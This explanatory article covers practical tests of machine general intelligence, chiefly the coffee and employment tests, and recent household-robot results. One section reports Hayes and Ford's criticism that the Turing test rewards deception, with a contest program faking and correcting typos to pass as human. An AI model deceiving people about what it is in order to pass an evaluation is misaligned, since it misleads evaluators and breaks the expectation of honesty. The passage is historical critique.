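# The coffee test, the employment test and other practical tests of general intelligence in machines

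## Where the tests came from and what they were meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that could learn and do about as wide a range of things as a person can. Between 2005 and the mid-2010s, several researchers proposed practical tests for it. Under each test, a machine counts as generally intelligent if it can match an ordinary human accomplishment: making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, doing the work that people do for pay, earning a university degree, or assembling flat-pack furniture.

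These are operational tests, which determine whether something has a property by checking whether it can do a stated thing. In a driving exam, for example, the examiner needs a route and a list of faults but no theory of good driving. This approach was attractive for general intelligence because nobody could agree on a theory of it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wrote in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) that one of the most common objections he met was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too ill-defined for anyone to say much about it.

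Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, often defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. This definition does not specify which goals or how complex they must be. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a more precise, mathematical definition in 2007, which scores a system by its average reward across all possible environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) explained why this did not suit their purpose. Human intelligence is broad but biased toward the kind of world people grow up in, and nobody had worked out how to describe that kind of world formally. Even if researchers had all agreed on the mathematics, they could not have used it to tell whether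 a given machine had reached the human level. The group settled for what it called a pragmatic goal, taken from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders. The goal was a machine that could learn to do any of the thousands of jobs that people do.

### Narrow and general systems

The tests are meant to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. A narrow system does the one kind of task people built or trained it for and cannot take up others without new engineering. A general system can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for.

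Adams and colleagues used two IBM machines to illustrate the difference between narrow skill and general intelligence. One of them, Deep Blue, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that even a small change to the rules of chess would have required the team to design and build a new system.

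In 2011 Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where questions can cover almost any topic. But adapting the same technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken heavy reprogramming and another round of people scoring data. Adams and colleagues compared this to operating on a person's brain every time a new sort of task came up. On this view, a system is narrow if each new task requires a lot of engineering, even if it can handle a wide range of topics. The group's first requirement for a general system is that it can take on new tasks without reprogramming.

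### Turing's test and the complaints against it

Alan Turing set the pattern for these tests in 1950. *The Turing Test* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that he thought the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and replaced it with a more precise one. In the best-known version, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine passes if judges get it wrong often enough. Later organisers chose their own details. The Loebner Prize, a contest dating from 1990, offered $100,000 for the first program to fool half the judges. Roughly, the terms were half an hour of free conversation in which the program also had to interpret sound and pictures.

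By 1995 some researchers wanted to retire the Turing test. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, objected that it rewards deception. To pass, a machine must hide any talent that people lack and constantly consider the impression it is making. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Following the test faithfully, they argued, would produce "an artificial con artist". They also thought it was a poor experiment, because a machine passes when a judge fails to notice a difference, which may show that the machine is intelligent or only that the judge asked poor questions.

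The other complaint is that a written conversation gives the machine nothing to look at, pick up or practise on. Hayes and Ford noted that the test sidesteps vision and robotics and ties the whole field to language. The test can also leave out learning, because a judge may try to teach the machine something but the rules don't require it. Nilsson considered this a serious omission because he wanted machines that start with modest built-in abilities and can be taught the rest.

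In 2005, Nilsson proposed replacing the conversation in Turing's game with employment. In a passage that the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall quotes in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson says that AI programs should be able to perform the jobs ordinarily done by humans, and that the fraction they can do acceptably would measure progress. This also addressed Hayes and Ford's complaint that Turing's game can register only complete success. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that his test was far too difficult. He would ask them what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

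### The sequence of proposals

The main steps came within about a decade:

- 2005: Nilsson proposed the employment test in *AI Magazine*.
- July 2007: Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told an interviewer that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", a remark that Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) took up within days. He was making a prediction and proposed no test.
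- October 2009: Researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap to AGI. Hall brought a protocol that turned Wozniak's remark into a test.
- 2012: Goertzel proposed the robot college student test, which a robot passes by taking a degree in the same way as human students. He and colleagues also boiled the coffee test down to a sentence.
- 2013: Muehlhauser lined up the coffee, college and employment tests with Turing's.
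- Mid-2010s: The flat-pack furniture test joined the list of proposed replacements for Turing's test.

The purpose of such tests is clearest from the Knoxville workshop. According to the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, which Hall wrote within days of the workshop, the participants began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow AI could. Turing's test was the classic candidate, but the group knew the objections that it sets too high a bar and tests the wrong thing, since the machine must fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence. The published roadmap has seven scenarios, including learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool and making coffee, with Nilsson's goal representing full human-level intelligence.

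In the Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?*, Hall explained that the coffee test is a short way of describing the complexity and adaptability he had in mind. The test's value therefore depends on how well the task represents those qualities. With the phrase "hand-coded", the organisers were guarding against programmers who write out each movement in advance. The phrase does not cover a system that learns one task from a very large number of examples and can do nothing else, although such a system is just as narrow.

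Muehlhauser put his four tests in what he called "(apparent) increasing order of difficulty": the Turing test, the coffee test, the college test and the employment test. He hedged at nearly every step, calling the coffee and college tests "probably" harder than what came before. Still, the order implies a checkable prediction that machines should pass the tests in that sequence. If a machine earned a degree while robots were still failing the coffee test, that would count against the prediction.

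Part of the ordering follows almost from logic, since a machine that could do every job on Nilsson's list could also make coffee. Adams and colleagues describe the coffee test as a special case of the employment test, and Hall points out in a piece for the Foresight Institute that one of the listed jobs, maid and housekeeping cleaner, includes making coffee. No such logic connects coffee with a university degree, and there Muehlhauser seems to have gone by how hard the tasks are for people. Adams and colleagues remark that most ten-year-olds can make coffee with a little experience, while a degree takes years of study after school. Muehlhauser doubted that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs.

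### What happened with chess

As Muehlhauser warned, AI researchers have been wrong before when they took a task's difficulty for humans as a sign that a machine would need general intelligence to do it. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the field's founders, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good held that a program of grandmaster strength would bring the world "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. People who play chess well make plans, recognise patterns and learn from their defeats, so it was reasonable to suppose that a machine would have to do the same.

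In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) traces how a method called minimax took over in computer chess. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a chosen depth, which gives a branching tree of possible games. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with a formula, for instance one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. It then works backwards to choose its next move, assuming that at each turn it will pick the branch that is best for itself and the opponent will pick the branch that is worst for it. Only the scoring formula requires any real knowledge of chess. The rest is arithmetic, so a faster computer can look further ahead and play better.

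Claude Shannon, who described the method in 1950, expected it to produce slow and weak players. He preferred programs that would pick out a few promising lines, as grandmasters do. But a minimax program won the first computer championships of the Association for Computing Machinery in the early 1970s, and researchers almost completely abandoned the approach he had favoured. Good made his forecast after that. Two decades later, Deep Blue searched 17 to 18 single moves deep on average.

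Newell, Shaw and Simon recognized that a program might play excellent chess using some device as unlike human thinking as the wheel is unlike the leg, and so explain nothing about the mind. They saw no sign of such a device, but they already had one in minimax. By Ensmenger's account, they added a shortcut to it that same year that lets a program skip whole branches of the tree of possible moves, which helped make minimax practical on ordinary computers.

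When Deep Blue won, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had to admit that only a year earlier he had told his students such a win was many years away. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) also remarked on how many people were now rushing to say that the machine was not actually intelligent. Some of them were probably changing the standard after the fact, but there was also a good reason to discount the result. Chess had been a promising test only because good play seemed to require broad intelligence, and Deep Blue played superbly but could do nothing else. Ensmenger concludes that the decades of work behind it yielded little fundamental theory.

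MIRI adds the self-driving car as a second example. Muehlhauser thought that if he had been a scientist in the 1960s, he might well have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, because it has to act alone, at speed, in the real world. Google's engineers built one partly by using "cheats" that he might not have thought of, such as mapping almost every road in the country in detail beforehand.

### False passes and false fails

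Deep Blue's victory was a false pass as a test of general intelligence, because a narrow system met the terms. How strongly a pass indicates generality depends on how much more likely a general system is to pass than a narrow one. A pass is strong evidence if a general system would probably succeed and a narrow one would almost certainly fail. Newell, Shaw and Simon assumed that a narrow system had almost no chance of passing at chess, but with enough computing power, it was almost certain to pass.

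A clever method for a single task can produce a false pass, and so can a bundle of narrow programs. Muehlhauser imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs and is superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most. A person's profile is not so different, but the bundle would not necessarily carry what it learned in one field over to another. Adams and colleagues saw the same risk in any evaluation that consists of a long list of tasks, because a simple program could look at each task and hand it to the matching specialist. They did not rule out that human intelligence works somewhat like this. Nilsson reviewed game playing, speech recognition, expert judgment and other skills that researchers had programmed in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). He asked whether some combination of these skills would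 add up to human-level AI, and left the question open.

The opposite error is the false fail, in which a general system does not meet a test's terms. Turing's test has produced at least one indisputable false fail. Hayes and Ford report that some judges at a Loebner contest marked a human participant as a machine because she wrote long, well-made paragraphs full of information. The practical tests can produce false fails for other reasons. A program without a body cannot make coffee, however much it understands about kitchens, and Muehlhauser himself reckons that no single human could do every job on a long enough list. Stricter terms can prevent one error while causing the other. Requiring a robot body excludes programs that can only talk, but it also excludes a general system that has no body.

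## The coffee test: its rules and the argument for it

Steve Wozniak made his remark about coffee in an interview that MIRI traces to PC World, 19 July 2007. When the interviewer asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, Wozniak said he thought so, but very slowly. In the passage that Charcoal Design quoted, he complained that every robot would "kind of do one thing well" and that none would ever make a cup of coffee. He listed what the job involves: walking to a house, opening the door, taking a wrong turn and going back, finding the kitchen, and spotting what might be a coffee machine. He estimated that a person needs 10 or 20 years of life to learn all that. He thought nobody could program it, because "you have to watch how other people make coffee".

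The blogger at Charcoal Design replied that this did not follow. Deep Blue never learned chess the way Kasparov did. Its programmers learned from its mistakes and coded the improvements, and the blogger thought programmers could do the same for any task they fully understood. So before anyone had turned coffee-making into a test, people were already arguing about whether a machine would have to learn it.

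Later writers often credit Wozniak with the test itself. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, calls him the first to propose it and cites a 2010 article in the magazine Fast Company. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists the same article among its sample of AGI definitions. But J. Storrs Hall had written his protocol in October 2009. According to Assembly's *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (2015), Wozniak did eventually issue a challenge, telling a trade-show audience in Chicago that somebody should build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup.

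In his report for the Foresight Institute, Hall described the task as a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI, meaning AGI with a body. The Latin phrase, "bridge of asses", is an old nickname for an early theorem in Euclid where weak students got stuck. A student who couldn't get past it wasn't ready for the rest of geometry, but one who did still had most of the book to learn. Adams and colleagues, including Hall, published nearly the same protocol in 2012 but called the task "a Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", which is a much bigger claim.

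### The full coffee test

The householder has agreed to host the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot starts outside the door of a typical house or apartment.

1. It finds a doorbell or knocker, or simply knocks. For this it needs vision and some control of its arm.
2. When someone answers, it explains itself and enters once the householder invites it in. This takes speech recognition, language and a little social sense. Adams and colleagues add some awkward cases that it should handle: it has knocked on the wrong door, the householder is out, or the householder doesn't want it inside.
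3. It finds the kitchen without bumping into people, walls, furniture or pets. If the householder points or leads the way, it has to understand the gesture and know when to follow.
4. It locates the coffee and the equipment, which means recognising objects it has never seen and looking for things that are out of sight.
5. It makes the coffee with whatever is there. It has to plan at several levels, from the order of the brewing steps down to the path of its arm, and it may have to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, correcting as it goes. If a part is missing, it has to judge whether that matters. A drip pot works without its top, but a percolator doesn't.
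6. It makes the coffee to the householder's taste, so it has to ask, and then turn an answer such as "not too strong" into an amount of coffee.
7. It serves the coffee in another room, which means carrying a full cup through a house it has only just entered.

The robot may ask questions throughout, and Hall notes that some steps require it to. Nobody may help it physically, so the householder can say which cupboard holds the filters but can't open it.

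Hall thought the main advance would be in coordinating these abilities, more than in any one of them. Robotics researchers usually arrange the scene and define the task beforehand, but in the coffee test "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". For example, in one task from the benchmark *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the cup and the beans are already at the coffee machine. The robot positions the cup, pours in the beans, puts down the bag, operates the machine and picks up the cup. These actions cover only part of the fifth step above.

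### The short coffee test

Most people who cite the coffee test mean a one-sentence version. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) used it in a blog post, *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, before Goertzel's 2012 paper. The machine must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". They add that this includes identifying the coffee machine, figuring out what the buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet.

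The sentence leaves out the householder, so the robot doesn't have to explain itself, ask how someone likes their coffee or serve it to them, and a robot that can't speak or understand speech could pass. It also omits the rule against physical help and the requirement that the home belong to someone unconnected with the team. The robot still has to search the home and use an unfamiliar machine. But the machine may be easier to use, since the sentence assumes one with buttons, while in the full test the robot has to use whatever the householder owns.

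Goertzel and Wigmore listed the sentence as a possible test of *partial* progress toward AGI, not as a definition of it, alongside understanding a story and learning an arbitrary video game. They warned that some researchers saw each of these tasks as the crux of AGI, while others thought a narrow system could game it. They thought the only way to find out who was right was for many people to try hard for a long time. Two years later, MIRI suggested that the sentence could "perhaps" serve as an operational definition of AGI.

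### The argument from cost

Hall argued that a narrow system would fail because of its cost. He accepted that a team could give its robot a database of every coffeemaker ever made. But the robot would also need the movements for operating each one, and those depend on things like the layout of the counter and the container the coffee comes in. With, say, 500 machines, 50 kinds of container and 100 counter layouts, there would be 2.5 million combinations. Programmers could save a lot of work by writing separate routines for parts of the task, such as one for jars and another for water tanks, but every routine would still have to adjust to where things were. Hall concluded that a practical robot would almost certainly need to generalise, reason by analogy and learn from example and practice.

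He also made an economic argument, which the 2012 article left out. He conceded that programmers could hand-code most of the skills, but pointed out that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper, so nobody who only wanted coffee would pay for the code. For a team that wanted its robot to use a stranger's equipment, the only economical approach would be to build general learning skills, which would also work for other chores. Adams and colleagues kept the conclusion and added that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat".

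This reasoning holds for a business that wants a useful robot, but it is weaker for a team that wants to pass the test for a prize or publicity. IBM, for example, had no practical need for a cheap way to win chess games when it built Deep Blue. The wording also doesn't quite rule out the built-in coffeemaker, because the robot must locate the household's equipment but no rule requires it to brew with that equipment.

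Hall chose a ten-year-old as the human baseline. He guessed that a child who spent a week watching and practising, in various homes and with various methods, could then make coffee in the vast majority of homes. The 2012 article omits the words "I would guess" but reports no trial with children. The week is compatible with Wozniak's 10 or 20 years, because the child has already spent ten years learning to walk, talk and handle things. The week also indicates how little coffee-specific training a general learner should need.

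### Robots that learn only kitchens

Hall compared general learning with hand-coding, but a team can also train a robot on many examples of the same kind of task. Splinter's *This roboservant will learn how to make you coffee* describes an early case. A robot that had learned to pull down on a cereal dispenser was able to use a coffee dispenser of similar shape, set at a different angle, though nobody had scripted that movement. Applying what it knew about one handle to another is useful but a long way from general intelligence.

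Vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, take this approach much further. A model trained on enough demonstrations of household chores might cope with a kitchen it has never seen and still be unable to repair an engine. If it passed the coffee test, that would be a false pass. Such a robot can learn other work from new demonstrations, but if it needs them for every kind of work, it is in much the same position as Watson, which Adams and colleagues counted as narrow.

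Hall's conclusion is more modest than the test's reputation. He expected a robot that could learn coffee-making and "any similar domestic chore". Even if his argument from cost is sound, it shows only that such a robot would be good at housework.

The full test is harder than the short one for a machine specialized in kitchen work, because it includes the conversation at the door and the question of taste. The machine's makers could add a language model to do the talking, which by 2026 is probably the easiest part to supply. They would still have to make the parts work together, and Hall expected that to be the hard part.

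Goertzel and Wigmore had a more general reason to expect false passes. Human-level intelligence might need, for example, ten components working together, so that a system with eight is badly impaired and one with six can hardly do anything. If building components that cooperate is also harder than building a simple program for one task, a narrow system will beat a half-finished general one on any single test, including the coffee test. They call this hypothesis "tricky cognitive synergy" and admit that they haven't proved it. It is in tension with the claim that the coffee test is extremely difficult to cheat, which Goertzel published with eleven co-authors.

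In the comments under their post, Richard Loosemore suggested a remedy, saying that a robot that passed would interest him only if the same system could show a history of learning skills up to and including coffee-making. Goertzel thought this sensible but also open to cheating, since a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. Testers could instead limit the robot to something like the child's week of practice and inspect its earlier training, though neither version of the coffee test requires this.

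### Failing for want of hands

A person who cannot use their hands may know exactly how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but they would fail the full test because the rules forbid physical help. An AI model with no robot body would also fail, since it could not ring the doorbell. Hall limited his claim to embodied AGI, so neither result is much of an objection to it, but people tend to omit that limit when they quote the test as a definition of AGI in general.

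Researchers disagree about whether physical abilities should count towards general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are the parts that move a robot). *Unsocial Intelligence* objects to such exclusions on the grounds that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement and that physical tasks seem no harder to define in testable terms. Either way, a failed coffee test is hard to interpret, because a robot may drop the cup due to bad planning or a poor gripper.

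One way to separate the two would be to have the AI look through a camera and tell a person where to search and which button to press. Adams and colleagues let a person stand in for the machine's vision or fine movement in some of their other scenarios, but not in this one. The person would have to follow instructions very literally, or they would solve much of the task with their own knowledge of kitchens.

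### What the protocol leaves open

The protocol doesn't say how many homes the robot must visit. If the test used only one home, a robot that succeeds in half of all homes would have an even chance of passing. To be 95 percent confident that a robot succeeds in at least nine out of ten homes, testers would need to see 29 successes in a row in randomly chosen homes. A robot that succeeds in exactly nine out of ten would do this less than 5 percent of the time.

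There is no pass mark either. The "vast majority of homes" in the protocol refers to the ten-year-old. Other gaps would cause arguments on the day:

- There is no time limit, so a robot that takes six hours might pass.
- Nothing settles whether it may start again after spilling the coffee, or return to the same home for another attempt.
- The house must be unfamiliar, but the team could still buy the hundred best-selling coffee machines and train on them for a year.
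- The ban on physical assistance doesn't mention teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. Allowing it would defeat the purpose.
- The protocol asks for a "typical" home without saying who chooses it. Elsewhere Hall wrote for the Foresight Institute of "any randomly-chosen home", which would stop a team from picking tidy apartments.

*RobotAgentBench* avoids some of these disputes by specifying that its task is complete when the coffee is ready and the robot has retrieved the cup. It can be that exact partly because its designers have already decided where everything goes. Adams and colleagues warned that a poorly specified test may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers can't easily repeat. But they were drawing up a roadmap rather than a competition, and they left performance measures for later work.

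### Hall's forecast

In a piece for the Foresight Institute from about 2010, Hall doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing, including Mahru-Z, a Korean robot maid backed by a project of $3 million a year. He thought part of the trouble was that nobody was putting enough processing power for serious AI into mobile robots. He expected robots in general to become usable in another decade (around 2020) and skilful in the decade after that (around 2030), but he never gave a date for one to pass the test.

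He had been too optimistic about housework before. In 1991 he offered the economist Robin Hanson a bet, staking $100 against $50 that by 1 January 2010 a robotic system could vacuum, dust and scrub the bathroom fixtures of an ordinary house. The bet also required that nobody had copied a living human brain into a computer by then. Those odds make sense only for someone who thinks the chance of winning is above two in three. In *I Was Wrong*, Hanson recalls that he declined because his own estimate ranged from one in five to four in five, and says that he should have accepted. Looking back, Hanson guessed that it would take at least two more decades before robots did over half of the cleaning in over half of American households.

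## Robots in unfamiliar kitchens and homes

Wozniak complained in 2007 that each robot did one thing well. By late 2026 a single model can fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and companies have started sending robots into homes from which they collected no training data. The coffee test requires a robot to use an unfamiliar coffee machine in an unfamiliar home. Developers have mostly tackled these two difficulties one at a time.

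### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Many of the leading household robots run on vision-language-action models. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, has given one of the fuller accounts of how such a model works. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the version the company released in April 2026.

Training starts from a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from pictures and text to answer questions about images. π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so it has learned something about what mugs look like before it controls a robot arm. The model is then trained on demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a chore by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images and the robot's joint positions and movements. Someone labels each recording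 with an instruction such as "open the fridge door".

The network learns to predict what the operator did next. At each moment it receives the recent images and joint positions together with the instruction, and it assigns probabilities to possible movements over the next short stretch of time. Training adjusts the parameters, written θ, to make the operator's real movements as probable as possible, on average, across all the recordings:

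maximise over θ the average of log πθ(next movements | recent observations, instruction)

The symbol πθ stands for the policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its movements. π0.7 predicts 50 small steps at a time, which is one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then π0.7 predicts again from new images.

π0.7 also learns from less tidy material, including failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work and videos of people doing chores. Mixing good and bad examples would normally teach a robot to behave like the average of them. To prevent this, the researchers attached notes on how fast each attempt was, how good it was on a scale of 1 to 5, and where it went wrong. At run time they simply ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a test on laundry, the model with these notes kept improving as the researchers added more and worse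 recordings, while a version without them could get worse.

### Why a new room or machine can break it

This procedure does not require the network to learn why the operator made each movement. In a kitchen much like the ones in the recordings, imitation may be enough. In another kitchen, where the counter is higher, the handle is on the other side or the light comes from behind, the predicted movement may be slightly off. That error leaves the gripper in a position that no operator demonstrated, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. A new coffee machine may also require a different movement. A robot trained only on recordings of button presses has no example to imitate when the machine has a lever.

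Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) ranks working in unfamiliar homes above agility as the biggest challenge in robotics. Every home has different objects in different places, so even a simple task changes from one home to the next.

Models can also pick up habits that happen to work in the training data. If a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, Ai and colleagues explain, the model will often ignore the instruction and repeat what it has seen. They tested this with instructions that reversed what their recordings showed. The recorded robots put dishes in a dish bin and rubbish in the trash, so they told the robot to put the rubbish in the dish bin and throw away the dishes. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings only showed food going the other way. Earlier models did poorly on both tasks, and π0.7 did much better. For the microwave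 task, it needed a second network, which generates a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later for the robot to use as a goal. In a coffee test, the equivalent habit would be reaching for the left-hand cupboard because the coffee was always there in training.

The roboticist Benjie Holson set robots 15 household challenges in 2025, and robots had done 11 of them within months. But he cautioned that a robot that had succeeded might fail with a different table or different lighting. The company Physical Intelligence attempted many of the challenges. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, puts its average reliability on them at around 52 percent. Rivière and Denain noticed that when a robot unlocked a door and a lockbox in one challenge, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to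 them that its training had covered those particular locks. The company had collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks. A robot can therefore learn a new skill quickly, but perhaps only for the objects it practised on. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill transfers unless somebody has shown that it does.

### Making coffee on a familiar machine

Several robots can make coffee. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh presented a robot arm that made coffee when asked in ordinary English. A large language model broke the request into steps and wrote code for the arm, using a stored library of example movements. Cameras and force measurements let the arm adjust as it worked, for instance when opening a drawer to look for a mug. This is a hybrid of the two approaches that Hall compared, since people supplied the basic movements and the model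 worked out how to combine them. However, the arm was already at a worktop, so it did not have to find the kitchen.

When Sunday, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, unveiled its wheeled robot Memo in November 2025, it showed the robot making espresso. Such a video shows that the robot succeeded at least once, but not how often it failed. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's later model, quotes Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, as saying that outsiders usually don't know how many attempts a robotics company's demonstration took or under what conditions. He wants companies to state which tasks a robot can do, where they tested it and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place.

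π0.7 has the best-documented espresso. To count as a success, the robot has to complete the whole sequence in order. It dispenses the ground coffee and presses it down, locks the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the grounds) into the correct part of the machine, runs the extraction for a double espresso, puts the cup on a saucer and moves it to the right. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 matched a specialist model that the company had previously trained on espresso by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system improves through trial and error. Among tasks that appear in the training data, as espresso does, they report that success rates are often above 90 percent.

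It is impressive that one general-purpose model can match the specialist, especially since it also folds laundry and builds boxes about as well as the specialists for those jobs. But its training data included recordings of the specialists' attempts, and when the researchers left out all recordings of earlier models at work, π0.7 did worse on espresso and on the other three tasks they checked. The espresso result is therefore good evidence that a robot can operate a fiddly machine reliably after a lot of practice at that task, but little evidence that it could use an unfamiliar coffee maker in a stranger's home.

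The model can also do some smaller parts of the job. In a memory test, it has to put exactly two scoops of beans into a grinder. It can press down the plunger of a French press, although the company had collected no robot data for that task. The robot gets its point only if it pushes the plunger through the coffee to the bottom. Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60 to 80 percent for unseen tasks, or for familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

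### Following instructions in unseen rooms

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received a sequence of three to six instructions leading to a goal. It had to rearrange and tidy things, interact with furniture and clean up spills. π0.7 did much better than the company's two previous models, and Ai and colleagues describe its success rate as high.

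That rate is the share of individual instructions the robot followed correctly, and following one instruction is easier than completing a whole scenario. If a robot follows 90 percent of its instructions and its errors fall at random, it will get through a sequence of five without a mistake only about 59 percent of the time. The person giving the instructions has also already decided what needs doing and in what order. In the coffee test, the robot has to make that plan itself after it has seen the kitchen.

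Still, these trials directly address the worry about changed tables and lighting. The earlier model, π0.5, could already hang up towels and make beds in new homes in 2025, although very few of its training examples came from mobile robots doing housework. By February 2026, Rivière and Denain counted laundry folding and tidying as exceptions to their general finding that household skills rarely transfer. They thought the harder problems remained unsolved even there, and the first they named was adapting to the controls of a new appliance.

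### Using an unfamiliar air fryer

Two months later came π0.7, the model that has come closest to meeting the coffee test's central demand. The researchers wanted it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own post about the model, reports that when given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task but did not finish.

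The robot did much better when a person coached it aloud, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The researchers then used the coaching from several sessions to train a higher-level part of the system to give the instructions itself. After that, the robot did the task about as well without a coach as it had with one. Nobody had to teleoperate it through the new task. Ai and colleagues got similar results with unloading an air fryer, toasting a bagel and two other kitchen tasks.

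The scores for these tasks measure progress through each task, not how often the robot completes it. Loading the air fryer is worth four points, one each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. A robot that does everything except close it scores 75 percent without finishing the task.

The protocol for the full coffee test bans only physical help, so a householder could arguably talk the robot through every movement without breaking the rules. That would defeat Hall's purpose, and it might not work, because the householder knows nothing special about robots, while a coach from the company can learn which phrases the model responds to. If a model has already trained on a coach's instructions, the task is no longer new to it.

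Even tasks described as "unseen" may have precedents in the training data. After a lot of searching, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in somebody's home, along with some related material in a public dataset. Neither looked much like what the robot did in the tests. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much training data it is hard to say which tasks are new, and that the model may mostly be remixing skills from elsewhere. They argue that generalisation consists of such remixing, and that a user will not care as long as the potato gets cooked. That seems right for someone who wants a useful robot, but whether a task is new matters more for the coffee test, because the protocol sets no limit on earlier training.

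The researchers also tested whether variety in the training data helps by training one model without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on short tasks that were new to it, although both had the same amount of data. This fits Hall's hunch that a robot would have to learn in general ways to cope with all the possible kitchens. It also suggests that the developer has to collect recordings of a great many different things before a robot can generalize in this way.

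Some failures have more to do with the robot's body than with its model. Physical Intelligence had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which it had no laundry recordings. It also asked ten of its most experienced operators to do the task by teleoperation. They had hundreds of hours of practice on other robots but had never folded shirts with those arms. The operators succeeded in 80.6 percent of trials and the model in 80 percent. Without the operators' result, researchers might have blamed the model's failures on poor generalisation. A coffee trial would be easier to interpret if a skilled operator also attempted it with the same robot.

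### Thirty homes and three chores

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, had its robots do the same chores in different homes. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the Bay Area and put its robots, running a new model called Helix 2.5, to work there "without any new training".

The three chores were tidying toys in a living room, folding towels and making a bed. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from Tencent's technology news service, sets out the rules, which were stricter than usual. Depending on the chore, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold the towels completely and place them in a basket, or pull the pillows and the corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave it flat. There was no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety.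 Staff set out the objects beforehand, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that none of the objects had appeared in the recordings for these chores.

The robots completed the whole task in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr). The site also reports that the evaluation was blind, which normally means that the people scoring a trial don't know which model is controlling the robot. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, gives rates of 67 percent for beds and 40 percent for toys. If each chore had a third of the trials, the rate for towels must have been about 62 percent.

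Figure also tested a model with the same design, trained on the same recordings of the three chores but without pretraining on Index, the company's huge collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model succeeded 9 percent of the time. None of the tested chores made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so the improvement from pretraining probably came mostly from recordings of people doing other things. The comparison shows that pretraining helps enormously. But because the weaker model had no pretraining at all, we can't tell whether Index is better than the web-based pretraining π0.7 started with.

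The previous model, Helix 02, needed recordings from the place where the robot would work. Helix 2.5 used half as many recordings of the chores and reached about the same success rate across 30 unseen homes as Helix 02 had at a single site. Helix 02 had already removed much of the hand-coding in Hall's calculations. Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a network that controls the robot's body and was trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion and practice in simulation.

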